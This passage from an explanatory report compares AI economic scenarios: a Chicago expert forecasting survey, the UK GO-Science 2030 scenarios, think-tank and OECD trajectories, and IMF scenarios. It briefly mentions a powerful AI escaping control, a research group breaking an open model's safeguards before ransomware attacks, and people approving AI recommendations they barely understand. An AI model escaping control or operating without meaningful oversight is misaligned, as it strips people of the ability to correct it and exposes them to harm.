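| Total factor productivity growth per year, 2045–2049 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| Labour-force participation, 2030 | 61.0% (57.3–65.0) | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% (54.7–62.3) |
| Labour-force participation, 2050 | 58.3% (50.0–65.0) | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% (45.5–61.0) |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% of households, 2030 | 73.2% (69.0–78.0) | 72.0% | 73.5% | 75.0% (69.8–80.4) |
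| Wealth held by the richest 10% of households, 2050 | 75.0% (69.0–80.2) | 73.1% | 75.0% | 80.0% (69.9–85.2) |

The unconditional growth forecast of 2.5% is higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with, most of which are near 2%. The changes forecast under rapid progress are large but have historical precedents. US growth averaged about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973, labor force participation was below 60% in the 1960s, and the richest tenth last held 80% of wealth in the late 1930s.

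The economists most often cited slow adoption as the reason very capable AI would change so little, noting that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

The dates in the survey also keep the first set of effects small. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the first growth forecast covers only the five years up to the beginning of 2030. Systems from the rapid scenario that arrived in the autumn of 2030 could not affect growth in that period. The 3.3% is therefore mainly a forecast of growth before the shock, and a finance ministry shouldn't use it to estimate what such systems would do once they exist.

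Unemployment changes little in the forecasts, reaching only 6% in 2030 if AI progress is rapid, compared with 11.9% in the Anthropic model's extreme scenario. Labor force participation falls much more by 2050, because people who give up looking for work no longer count as unemployed. An official who watched only the unemployment rate could miss most of the displacement.

Karger and colleagues estimate that AI would account for about 10 million lost jobs by 2050 with rapid progress. Forecast labor force participation is 59.2% in the slow scenario and 55.0% in the rapid one. The United States has about 270 million people aged 16 and over outside the armed forces and institutions, so the gap of 4.2 percentage points equals about 11 million people, which the team rounded down to 10 million. But some of these people might stop working because they could afford to, as a few respondents suggested.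 Worlds with rapid and slow progress may also differ in ways other than AI.

### Putting the scenarios back together

The rule from the law-firm example, weighting each conditional forecast by its probability, applies here too. For growth from 2025 to 2029, the economists' figures give

0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.6% + 0.140 × 3.3% ≈ 2.5%,

which matches their unconditional forecast. For participation in 2050, the same calculation gives 57.6%, a little below their forecast of 58.3%. A small gap like this doesn't mean that the economists contradicted themselves, because the rule is exact for averages and the published figures are medians.

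The unconditional forecast depends little on the chance of rapid progress. Slow and moderate progress together imply growth of about 2.3%, one percentage point less than rapid progress does. If the chance of rapid progress rose from 14% to 30%, the unconditional forecast would rise by only about 0.16 points (0.16 × 1.0).

In February 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel put a shorter version of the same questions to a different group of experts, which provides a rough check on the Chicago study. The panel's median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the Chicago median, but both groups forecast growth of 2.5%.

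### How the groups compare

The groups' median unconditional growth forecasts for 2025–2029 were all 2.4% or 2.5%. Every group considered rapid progress the least likely scenario, with average probabilities ranging from 12.6% among superforecasters to 18.1% among the public.

They differed more about the long-term effects of rapid progress.

| With rapid progress | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
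|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year, 2045–2049 | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Labour-force participation, 2050 | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 58.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% of households, 2050 | 80% | 80% | 75% | 80% |

The AI experts also expected the labour share to drop to 40% by 2050 with rapid progress, while the economists expected 45%. The AI experts forecast faster growth than the economists but a lower income for the median household ($95,000 compared with $100,000), so they expected a smaller share of the gains to reach that household.

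The medians hide even larger differences within the groups. With rapid progress, the middle half of AI experts forecast growth of 3.1% to 10% for 2045–2049, compared with 3.0% to 4.5% for the middle half of economists. The median forecast for participation in 2050 with rapid progress was 55%, but when the team combined the economists' individual probability distributions, there was about a one-in-seven chance that it would be below 45%. In that case, tens of millions of people would have left the workforce by then.

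### Do they disagree about AI or about economics?

Karger and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary forecasters. The first gives rapid AI progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% with it and 2% without it, or 4.4% overall. The second gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% with it and 2.4% without it, or about 2.8% overall. If the first forecaster also gave rapid progress a 10% chance, their overall forecast would fall to 2.6%, close to the second's. The two therefore disagree mostly about how likely rapid AI progress is.

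The survey data suggest that economists disagree more about how rapid AI progress would affect growth than about how likely it is. The middle half of economists gave rapid progress a 7% to 20% chance. Because rapid progress adds only about one percentage point to growth, that range changes the growth forecast by about 0.13 percentage points. The middle half of growth forecasts for the rapid scenario ranged more widely, from 2.9% to 4.5%. In contrast, the economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree mainly about how capable AI will become.

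To measure this, the team combined slow and moderate progress into one scenario and split the total variance of the economists' forecasts into parts. For growth up to 2030, about 84% of the variance came from individual economists' own uncertainty, 16.1% from different expectations about growth within the same scenario, and 0.3% from different probabilities of rapid progress. For participation in 2050, different expectations within the same scenario accounted for 39.7% of the variance, and different probabilities of rapid progress for 0.2%. By this measure, nearly all the disagreement among the economists is about what would happen in a given scenario.

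The size of the last part is

(variance of the probabilities) × (difference in expected growth between the scenarios)².

If the economists had thought rapid progress would add ten points to growth instead of one, this part would be a hundred times as large, even with the same probabilities. Their disagreement about capability matters so little because most of them expect capability to have a small effect. Someone who expects advanced AI to cause explosive growth has good reason to care a lot whether the probability of such AI is 7% or 20%.

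The 16.1% also includes disagreement about things other than AI. About two-thirds of it comes from the combined slow and moderate scenario, where economists may disagree because of their views on immigration or trade. The 16.1% also includes any disagreement about whether progress will be slow or moderate, which concerns capability. The conclusion still holds for 2030, because different growth forecasts within the rapid scenario alone account for 5.6% of the variance, far more than 0.3%.

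The conclusion is less secure for 2050 because the scenarios stop at the end of 2030, and respondents had to imagine the next 20 years of AI progress themselves. Two economists could agree that progress will be moderate until 2030 but expect completely different AI in 2045, and the team's method would count this as a disagreement about economics.

### Which policies they support

The survey described six policies, each with a cost or a way to pay for it, and asked whether the government should adopt them.

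| Policy | Support among economists | Support among the public |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining, with up to $25,000 a year for displaced workers | 71.8% | 78.5% |
| Unemployment benefits of 75% of former pay for up to 18 months | 62.3% | 64.0% |
| A "Manhattan Project" for AI, costing 0.4% of GDP a year | 55.8% | 44.6% |
| Universal basic income of $1,000 a month | 37.4% | 47.9% |
| A tax on heavy users of electricity for AI | 30.5% | 55.2% |
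| A guaranteed job paying at least $15 an hour | 13.7% | 57.1% |

The economists didn't always favour the policies they expected to do most for growth or participation. They expected the job guarantee to raise participation more than any other policy, but few supported it. They expected better unemployment benefits to have no effect on either measure, but most supported them, some as a way to stabilise society. They expected basic income to lower participation by two percentage points. The policy included a new 15% tax on goods and services, so some of the opposition may be to the tax.

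The team asked what effects each policy would have, both unconditionally and with rapid progress, but asked about support for the policies only once, without specifying a scenario. The economists considered rapid progress unlikely, so their preference for retraining is weak evidence of what they would recommend if it happened. Several wrote that retraining might not keep up with automation in that case, and some respondents thought a basic income would become inevitable.

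### Forecasting a world nobody has seen

Each scenario combines several abilities that may not arrive together. One respondent might picture rapid progress as highly capable software with much less capable robots, while another includes the robots that can fix plumbing. They would then give different forecasts for construction jobs even if they agreed on the economics. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in software and slower progress in robotics. The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, so it covers both AI that barely meets the description and AI that far exceeds it.

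The survey may have influenced the answers. Respondents saw graphs of past data next to the forecasting questions, and the team accepts that these may have kept forecasts too close to history. The instructions for the scenario question also included the average answers of an earlier expert panel, which had given moderate progress 47.9%, close to the economists' average of 47.4%. The economists may have reached their figure independently, but they may also have started from the panel's average.

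It may also be too hard to imagine an economy in which AI can run a film studio as well as a highly competent chief executive. The economists' wide ranges show that they recognised some of this difficulty. But a range can only account for possibilities its author thought of, and experience with electricity may be a poor guide to a technology that can do research.

No one will be able to score most of the conditional forecasts, because at most one of the three scenarios can happen. On average, the economists estimated an 86% chance that the rapid scenario won't happen, in which case their forecasts for it can't be tested. The survey included a few questions that can be scored early, such as the unemployment rate in March 2026 and the revenue of the largest AI company at the end of that year. Accurate answers to those would show that a respondent understands the present economy, but they would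 be only weak evidence that the respondent can forecast the economy under rapid progress.

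## The UK government's five scenarios for 2030

*AI Scenarios 2030* describes five versions of the year 2030 that government departments can use to test their plans. Britain's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers on scientific evidence, published it in June 2026 and wrote it with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. GO-Science deliberately gives no probabilities for the scenarios, unlike the experts in the Chicago survey, who gave one for every scenario.

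### From 32 combinations to five

The method dates from 2023, when GO-Science made its first set of scenarios. It consulted more than 70 experts, chose five critical uncertainties and gave each two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which made 32 combinations. The team tested every outcome against every other and discarded combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

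For the 2026 set, GO-Science rewrote the evidence and the stories but kept the framework. It does not describe a second round of elimination. There are now six uncertainties: capability, distribution (how many companies and countries can build or afford the best systems), security (whether AI stays under control and out of criminal hands), adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. Officials from 13 government bodies took part in workshops. The outside advisers included Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Anton Korinek, who also worked on the Anthropic Institute's model.

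In an annex, GO-Science sets out which outcomes tend to go together. Rapid gains in capability usually mean lower security, because safety work lags behind. Higher security can mean more job losses, because employers let a reliable system work unsupervised. A scenario can depart from these tendencies if its story explains why. In Augmented Growth, for example, AI is both capable and secure because earlier dangerous incidents pushed developers and governments to work harder on safety.

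The scenarios follow three trajectories for AI capability to 2030. If progress slows, AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks. If progress continues, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks, and if it accelerates sharply, AI outperforms experts at nearly all of them. The scores run from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest).

| Scenario | Capability | Displacement | Security | Cooperation | Distribution | Adoption |
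|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 (slows) | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Open Frontier | 1 (slows) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 (continues) | 2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 (continues) | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Take-Off | 5 (takes off) | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The scores are relative to what GO-Science considers plausible for 2030, so even a 1 for capability means AI that writes nearly all code. They are also rough, as Slow Burn scores 3 for distribution in its own chapter but 2 in the annex on updates.

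In these scenarios, more capable AI doesn't always eliminate more jobs. In Open Frontier, AI progress has slowed, but companies can cheaply adapt open-weight models (which anyone can download and modify) and use them to replace junior staff and some middle managers. AI is much more capable in Augmented Growth, but law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people in charge of most tasks, and real wages grow as fast as they did in the 2000s. None of the Anthropic Institute's three scenarios describes such a future.

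None of the five scenarios combines high capability with low adoption. GO-Science accepts that this could happen if laws, costs or habits limit adoption, and many economists in the Chicago survey expected something close to it. A department that used only these five scenarios would not be prompted to consider the effects of excellent AI that most organisations barely use.

### Slow Burn and Transformation Economy

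In Slow Burn, AI spreads about as fast as electricity did in the early 20th century. Progress slows after 2028 because computing power and specialised training data run short. A fall in the AI market that year reduces credit and business investment in Britain, though it doesn't cause a recession. Well-funded companies in finance, technology, professional services and life sciences use AI the most. Employers hire fewer juniors or cut the most routine jobs, especially in software, customer service and accountancy. People who change careers often take a large pay cut.

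In Slow Burn, schools and hospitals lose few jobs, and public opposition discourages some of them from using AI at all. The government faces hostile states that use AI agents to argue with voters online before elections, and populist parties that campaign against AI.

In Transformation Economy, the faster of the two scenarios, companies adopt AI at an unprecedented pace. From 2029, AI can do most of what a remote employee does for much less than a salary. Most firms automate such jobs, and only half of the people they replace find new work. Entry-level hiring collapses while demand for experienced staff holds up, so shortages develop when experienced staff leave and nobody has been trained to replace them.

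Patients benefit from better diagnosis and personal treatment plans. But AI also gives everyone expert help with legal and technical documents, and the extra activity overwhelms institutions. The government collects less income tax while paying more in benefits. Much of the profit from AI goes abroad because two American companies dominate the market.

Unemployed and worse-paid people then spend less, which cancels almost all the growth AI should have brought. In Take-Off, even more people lose their jobs, but the economy grows as fast as it did in the post-war boom because the rich buy more luxuries and companies invest heavily. Citrini and the Anthropic Institute disagreed about who would buy what AI produces, and GO-Science has put each answer in a scenario. Investment seems to make much of the difference. Take-Off includes a boom in building AI infrastructure in Britain, whereas Britain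 in Transformation Economy relies on data centres elsewhere in Europe. Without figures for either, a finance ministry can't work out how much investment would be enough.

The scenarios' consequences are generally too vague to check. In the Transformation Economy scenario, unemployment reaches "recession-era levels", which in Britain could mean about 8%, as in 2011, or almost 12%, as in 1984. GO-Science also names no indicators, and instead tells departments to ask what they would have to measure to know which scenario was approaching.

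### Leaving out British policy

None of the scenarios includes new British government policy. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), the published version of the first set, calls this "policy off". Leaving new policy out lets officials use a scenario such as Transformation Economy to compare Britain with and without, for example, a new benefit for displaced office workers.

GO-Science recommends three exercises. In a stress test, a department tries its plan in each scenario and looks for where the plan fails. In backcasting, it chooses a future it wants and works backwards to the steps that would lead there. In the third, it adds a surprise, such as finding that safety checks don't work because nobody can test a general-purpose system in every use.

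The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios to its own field and interviewed clinicians, regulators and AI companies about the results. It used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, because it assumed AI would be highly capable and wanted to know how Britain would deploy and govern it. This simplified the exercise, but the department dropped the two scenarios that would have shown how a hospital plan can also fail because the expected AI is late or unreliable.

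Because the scenarios leave out policy, they also can't be forecasts for Britain. They describe what would happen if unemployment rose and the government did nothing new about it, which GO-Science itself called implausible in the first set. They are like conditional forecasts whose condition almost certainly won't hold, so events in 2030 can't show whether they were right.

The rule is also hard to follow consistently. In Augmented Growth, allies including the EU and the Five Eyes countries have agreed on safety standards for the most capable AI. Britain belongs to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, so it has apparently already joined the agreement. A Foreign Office team can't use that scenario to test whether Britain should join.

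### A training course in all five futures

The first set of scenarios listed improving AI skills as a "low regret" policy because every scenario looks better if more people can use AI safely and effectively. For example, the Department for Education could pay for a one-year course that teaches office workers to supervise AI agents.

In Slow Burn, the course suits the work because many office workers spend their days managing and checking several AI agents. But only a few sectors use AI heavily. Legal liability and public distrust limit its use in the others, and a course can't do much about either, so the department might train far more people than employers want.

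More companies need these skills in Open Frontier. The scenario also has many competing suppliers and frequent cyberattacks, so a course built around one company's software would soon be out of date. Students would have to learn how to check models whose safeguards someone may have removed.

The course works best in Augmented Growth, where people direct teams of agents and companies create many jobs integrating and overseeing AI. However, workers there lose some of their skills and struggle when the systems fail, so the course should make students do part of the work by hand.

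The course would do much worse in Transformation Economy, because it would prepare people for jobs that are disappearing. Agents complete whole projects, and people overrule them less and less. The new jobs require manual skill, physical presence or human contact, so the department would do better to train carers and builders, but it would have less tax revenue to pay for this. The course could do harm in Take-Off, where people approve almost every AI recommendation, including ones they hardly understand. A certificate in AI oversight would make their approval look more meaningful than it is.

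A course in supervising AI is therefore useful in three of the scenarios and a poor investment in the other two. The department could still fund it if colleges were able to switch quickly to other courses. The department would first have to decide what would trigger the switch, such as a fall in the share of displaced office workers who find another office job within a year.

### What GO-Science revised

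GO-Science wrote the first set of scenarios quickly for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and published it only in April 2025. One of the set's clearest faults was giving "AI Disrupts the Workforce" a score of only 3 for adoption. The scenario that replaced it, Transformation Economy, scores 5, because AI can't displace workers on a large scale unless many firms use it. The first set also treated adoption and job losses as a single uncertainty, which made it hard to describe a future with widespread AI and stable unemployment.

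Slow Burn replaces an earlier slow-progress scenario, "AI Disappoints", in which investors had lost interest in AI and were looking for the next big development. GO-Science now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint so completely, because companies could find new uses for existing systems even if progress slowed.

"AI Wild West" became Open Frontier, and GO-Science lowered its capability score from 3 to 1 because AI had improved so much by 2026 that the systems in the story now represented a slowdown. Scores from the two editions therefore aren't comparable.

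GO-Science also merged two overlapping scenarios about very advanced AI into Take-Off. They had scored 4 and 1 for safety, and Take-Off scores 1. This freed a place for Augmented Growth, a largely favourable future. The first set had deliberately left out such futures because most of the experts consulted thought the benefits of AI would depend on government action. Including one makes the set a better test, since a government can also waste money preparing for a disaster that doesn't come.

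### Two other constructions

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, started from nine yes-or-no factors, but the scenarios in its report *The future of AI* differ mainly in whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer dominates or several compete. The report has five stories with two endings each.

GO-Science mostly describes a single year, whereas the think tank's stories follow events over time and branch. In "Plateau", AI progress is already stalling when a fictional company stakes its future on a 2027 training run that uses five times the computing power used for any earlier public model. If the run disappoints, AI shares crash and people settle into using cheap, modest AI. If it succeeds, a rival soon releases a similar model for anyone to download. A research group breaks the model's safeguards by December, and ransomware then hits retailers, logistics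 companies and local governments. By mid-2028 the United States, the EU and China have banned the open release of large models.

Governments act in this story, so it includes an institutional lag of about half a year between the broken safeguards and the ban. GO-Science's rule would exclude that lag. But a ministry can't use this ending to test such a ban, because the ban is already in it.

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), concentrates on AI capability. It describes four possible courses, from stalled to accelerated progress. The OECD says these draw on experts' views and a trial version of its AI capability indicators. Other organisations can use the four courses as a starting point and add the economic effects.

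For a workshop in Washington in July 2026, the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and campaign groups, created two scenarios based partly on the OECD's work. In the "Slow" scenario from its *Steering AI’s Economic Impacts, Before They Arrive*, people work fewer hours than they want and their incomes become less stable, but unemployment doesn't rise enough to make governments respond. In "Fast", jobs disappear more quickly than new ones appear, and tax and welfare systems can't adapt in time.

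The workshop had 46 participants from AI companies, unions, civil society and international organisations. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* reports that those discussing the United States generally wanted more training in both the Slow and Fast scenarios, while those discussing the rest of the world were more likely to consider it useful mainly in Slow. The latter view matches how the invented course fared in GO-Science's scenarios. Some groups proposed triggers that would expand unemployment insurance automatically. Others replied that governments have historically built such policies only after a crisis. Many participants doubted that any of their proposals were big enough for Fast.

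These projects are not fully independent. Hamish Hobbs, the first author of the OECD paper, also advised GO-Science and the Centre for Future Generations, which consulted Kokotajlo and Lifland of *AI 2027* too. Several of the projects include both a slowdown and a rapid acceleration, but this agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if the teams had worked independently.

### Equal space for unequal chances

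One objection to this method is that it makes unlikely worlds look as likely as probable ones. Suppose five independent yes-or-no factors each have an 80% chance of "yes". The chance of five yeses is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, while the chance of five noes is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. Five yeses are about a thousand times as likely as five noes, but each outcome counts as one of the 32 combinations.

Checking for coherence doesn't solve this, because a coherent story can still be very unlikely. The experts' vote in 2023 may even have made the problem worse, since they chose scenarios for their diversity, and the most diverse set tends to include extremes.

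GO-Science didn't choose its five scenarios in proportion to their likelihood. Two have slow progress, two have continued progress and one has a take-off. Readers may also mistake these counts for probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%.

The planners reply that scenarios shouldn't be given probabilities. GO-Science argues that in deep uncertainty, where even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, more data and calculation can't produce reliable odds. Its scenarios also overlap, and the real future may mix several of them, so their probabilities wouldn't have to add up to 100%. The Centre for Future Generations considered giving likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted readers to think about the decisions that lead to each future. Researchers have run experiments to test whether such exercises improve officials' judgement.

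GO-Science does make some judgments about likelihood, though. One of its key findings is that the market for the most advanced AI "is expected to remain highly concentrated" towards 2030, whereas in Open Frontier many companies and countries compete in that market. GO-Science therefore seems to consider at least this part of Open Frontier less likely than the alternative, and saying so directly would help departments decide where to spend their time.

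The planners' answer is good enough for a policy that helps in every scenario, because nobody needs probabilities to choose it. It isn't enough for the training course, which helps in some scenarios and wastes money in others. Suppose the course brings a net gain of £300 million in Slow Burn, Open Frontier and Augmented Growth, and a net loss of £200 million in the other two. For simplicity, assume that exactly one of the five happens. If p is the chance of Transformation Economy or Take-Off, the expected gain in millions of pounds is

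300 × (1 − p) − 200 × p = 300 − 500p,

which is positive as long as p is below 60%. The minister doesn't need a precise probability for each scenario, only a view on whether the two bad ones together are more or less likely than that.

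## The IMF's macroeconomic scenarios

GO-Science wrote its scenarios for one country, but the International Monetary Fund (IMF) also has to consider how a shock in one country reaches others. The IMF monitors the economies of its 191 members and lends to governments in financial trouble. It has run two scenario exercises on AI. One was a workshop in December 2025 on what extremely capable AI would do to the world economy. The other was a set of three AI scenarios in the IMF's October 2026 forecasts. In the worst of these, investors lose confidence in AI.

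### Same AI, two speeds of adoption

The IMF held the workshop with the University of Virginia's Economics of Transformative AI Initiative, headed by Anton Korinek. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. It is a staff note and does not necessarily represent the IMF's official views. After a day of presentations, about 30 IMF staff and 15 outside experts split into six groups. The outside experts came from nine organisations, including the US Federal Reserve, Google DeepMind and RAND. Each group discussed its scenario twice, first assuming that governments changed nothing and then that they responded.

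Both scenarios assume that AI advances as fast as the heads of leading AI companies predict, which is much faster than typical economic forecasts imply. AI reaches the level of human experts within five years, and by the early 2030s it can do most cognitive and physical work. The scenarios differ only in how quickly societies adopt it.

In "baseline diffusion", many countries restrict AI and protect existing jobs. Licensing rules require costly human supervision, and safety standards slow the spread of robots in construction and mining. In 2027 investors find that AI is earning less than they had hoped, and companies that raised money to build data centres get into financial trouble. In "runaway diffusion", there are few rules, and AI agents help spread the technology. Robots build more robots, and some companies have no employees.

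Capability is the same in both scenarios, so the differences in outcome come from adoption. In the Anthropic Institute's three scenarios, capability and adoption rise together, so their effects can't be separated. The IMF's slower scenario comes close to one that GO-Science's set lacks, in which AI is very capable but many organisations hardly use it. Calling the IMF's slower scenario the "baseline" is misleading, because Barhoumi and colleagues write that policymakers can't assume any single baseline for AI.

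### What the workshop found

**Growth.** Participants expected AI to raise productivity and output in both scenarios, and by more in the runaway one. In the slower scenario, lightly regulated industries pull ahead of others. Speakers on the first day had stressed the limits to growth, such as electricity supply and tasks that need a person to be present.

Jobs disappear in both scenarios, but in the slower one licences, unions and political influence protect older workers. More of the losses therefore fall on young people, some of whom give up looking for work. Barhoumi and colleagues also describe research by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson on how the effects of automation depend on which part of a job it replaces. Satellite navigation replaced the hardest part of driving a taxi, knowing the streets, so more people could do the job and pay stagnated or fell. Proofreading software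 instead removes easy work and leaves the hard part to fewer, better-paid people. Pay and employment could therefore change quite differently in two occupations that are equally exposed to AI.

In the runaway scenario, people who lose their jobs default on their loans, and banks that lend heavily to consumers suffer losses and tighten credit. The Citrini memo describes a longer chain of events, through private credit and life insurers, with a similar result. Workshop participants added the risks that data-centre equipment becomes obsolete before its owners have paid for it and that trading systems built on similar AI all sell at once.

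**Public budgets.** Participants expected income tax revenue to fall and spending on benefits to rise, as in GO-Science's Transformation Economy, and thought a higher corporate tax would make up only part of the loss. The problem is worst for countries that buy AI from abroad, because they lose tax on wages while the profits are made in other countries.

Governments could also pay more interest before AI has done anything for growth. If investors expect an AI boom, they may demand higher interest rates straight away. Setting aside the rest of the budget, a government's debt as a share of GDP changes each year by roughly

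(real interest rate − growth rate) × debt as a share of GDP.

If a country's debt equals its GDP, a real interest rate of 2% and growth of 2% keep the ratio of debt to GDP steady. If the interest rate rises to 4% and growth stays at 2%, the ratio rises by about two percentage points a year once the government has refinanced its old debt. Barhoumi and colleagues saw little evidence that markets were pricing in very rapid growth. Bond yields have since risen sharply, but The Irish Times' *International Monetary Fund warns of AI-driven market correction in global economy* (2026) attributes this to inflation and government debt.

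Rich countries gain most because they have better infrastructure, more skilled workers and easier access to finance. Cheap robots also let manufacturers move production back to rich countries, which would deprive poorer countries of the export industries that made others rich. None of the nine outside organisations is based in an emerging economy, so the findings on these countries rest largely on what IMF staff know about them.

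The workshop identified mechanisms but produced few numbers. The note gives no figures for growth, unemployment or lost tax revenue in either scenario, so a finance ministry can use it to list its weak points but not to decide how large a reserve it needs.

### The October 2026 scenarios

The IMF's October forecast puts global growth at 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027. War in the Middle East has raised energy prices, but investment in AI has offset much of the damage. According to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), the forecast assumes, among other things, that oil and gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz will resume by March and that the boom in demand for AI will moderate.

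*全球豪赌AI，国际货币基金组织推演三种结局* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese summary of reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, describes three other scenarios the IMF considered. In the productivity scenario, companies use AI widely, and output grows strongly without much inflation. In the shortage scenario, AI works as promised, but chipmakers and other suppliers can't keep up with demand. Inflation and interest rates rise and growth weakens for a while, but the productivity gains still come later.

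In the collapse scenario, investors lose confidence because AI disappoints or AI companies earn far less than expected. Investment in the United States falls, share prices crash, the dollar weakens and Asian exports decline. The IMF added that a powerful AI system escaping control, or a devastating cyberattack using AI, could also destroy confidence.

Press reports give different figures for the damage. 凤凰网 reports that global growth in 2028 would be up to 1.3 percentage points lower. *IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt* (2026) puts global GDP 1.1% lower by 2028 and US output 1.8% lower. The two global figures are close, but the first measures growth in a single year and the second measures the level of output. Daily Sabah's *World leaders weigh on AI's role as driver of growth, its risks* gives a loss of only 0.4% of global GDP by 2028. This figure may describe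 a milder shock, because the sentence Daily Sabah quotes with it resembles the wording of the IMF's separate Global Financial Stability Report. Anyone who uses one of these figures needs to know how large a fall in investment and share prices it assumes.

### From American data centres to Asian factories

The collapse would reach other countries mainly through trade and wealth. If American companies cancelled $100 billion of data-centre spending, $60 billion of which would have paid for imported equipment, the direct loss to US output would be $40 billion, and the countries that make the equipment would lose the other $60 billion. Imports therefore reduce both the US loss in the collapse and the US gain from the boom.

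Taiwan and South Korea provide almost two-thirds of the extra trade in computing hardware, according to Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists*, while the United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net AI-related imports. South Korea's exports in September 2026 were more than 80% higher than a year earlier. According to Khaleej Times' *IMF says AI investment keeps global growth around 3%* (2026), IMF head Kristalina Georgieva said AI investment could add 0.5 to 1 percentage point to growth in Asia's advanced economies. Those economies would lose that boost if the investment stopped.

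Falling share prices spread the shock beyond the chip industry. Households that own shares feel poorer and spend less, and companies find it harder to raise money. A weaker dollar also makes imports more expensive for Americans, so foreign exporters in other industries lose sales.

Most of the loss in world output would fall outside the United States. The US produces about 15% of world output after adjusting for price differences between countries, as the IMF does when it calculates global growth. A 1.8% fall in US output would therefore lower world output by only about 0.27% (0.15 × 1.8%). For world output to fall by 1.1%, output in the rest of the world would have to fall by about 1% on average (0.83 / 0.85). The loss would presumably be larger for hardware exporters.

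Petya Koeva Brooks, the IMF's deputy research director, told Reuters that even this shock was unlikely to reduce growth to global recession levels. If growth in 2028 would otherwise match the 3.4% forecast for 2027, a loss of 1.3 percentage points would reduce it to 2.1%. But a few countries can suffer a severe slump even when global growth stays above recession levels. On the day the IMF published its forecast, a sell-off of AI-related shares lowered South Korea's main share index by 5.5%.

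### Capability shocks and expectation shocks

The workshop began with a capability shock, since participants had to imagine AI that could do most human work. The October collapse is an expectation shock, a sudden change in what people believe AI will earn, which can happen without any change in what AI can do.

Much of the present boom comes from companies building data centres in the expectation of future profits, which raises demand now. Business Standard quotes the IMF as saying it "remains to be seen" whether this will lead to faster productivity growth. Growth of 3.1% in 2026 is therefore poor evidence that AI has made the world more productive.

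| | Investors stay confident | Investors lose confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI raises productivity | Strong growth, though inflation comes first if chips run short | AI companies and their lenders lose money while customers still gain |
| AI disappoints | Investment supports growth for a time | Investment, share prices and exports fall, with little productivity growth to replace them |

The 2026 boom could still fit either row of the left-hand column. The workshop's slower scenario moves to the top right in 2027, when investors lose confidence even though AI keeps improving.

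In the top right, AI raises productivity but the companies that sell it earn less than expected. This is easy to overlook because good technology usually seems good for its sellers. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), published in April, warned that competition could lower expected AI profits "even if productivity gains are realized". In the contract review example, a lawyer charges $100 and an AI company charges $64. If a rival offers an equally good AI review for $10, clients save $90 per contract instead of $36, but the first company has to match the price and loses 84% of its revenue per contract. If it borrowed to build data centres on the assumption that it could charge $64, it may struggle to repay its lenders.

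A capability gain and a fall in expectations push output in opposite directions. In January 2026, the IMF estimated that faster AI adoption could add up to 0.3 percentage points to global growth that year, while a market correction could subtract about 0.4, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IMF Sees AI Lifting Growth but Warns of Correction Risk*. When both happen at once, the fall in expectations will probably have the larger effect at first, because companies can cancel a data centre in a week, but customers need years to reorganise their work around cheaper AI. Georgieva similarly said in Bangkok that people overestimate the short-term benefits of a new technology, underestimate the long-term ones and may pull out when the early results disappoint them.

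The two kinds of shock also hit different workers. Better AI threatens office staff whose tasks it can do. A collapse in AI investment threatens the people who build data centres and make chips, while some office staff keep their jobs for longer because their employers can't afford to reorganise. If unemployment rises, a labour ministry should therefore check which occupations are losing jobs before it pays for retraining.

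Central banks would normally raise interest rates in the shortage scenario, to contain inflation, and cut them in the collapse. Kevin Warsh, chair of the Federal Reserve, thinks AI will expand what the economy can produce in the long run but expects a "bumpy" path.

### Why the IMF gives no probabilities

The IMF stressed that the collapse was not a forecast and didn't say which of its three scenarios was most likely. Its forecast is what it expects under its stated assumptions, while a scenario changes some of those assumptions and shows how far output would move from the forecast. The loss of 1.1% is thus a conditional forecast, and the IMF's economists choose the condition. If they assumed a bigger fall in share prices, they would get a bigger loss, but the collapse would be no more likely.

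The workshop note comes closest to explaining why the IMF's scenarios have no probabilities. Its scenarios were meant to prepare governments for "out-of-distribution events", or events unlike any in past data. Like GO-Science's appeal to deep uncertainty, this is a good reason not to give precise odds but a weaker reason to say nothing about likelihood. The IMF does say something about likelihood elsewhere. According to The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026), its chief economist, Silvana Tenreyro, described the risks to growth as "tilted to the downside". That judgement covers war, public debt, extreme weather and AI together, so readers cannot infer the IMF's view of AI from it.

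### From world output to a bank's losses

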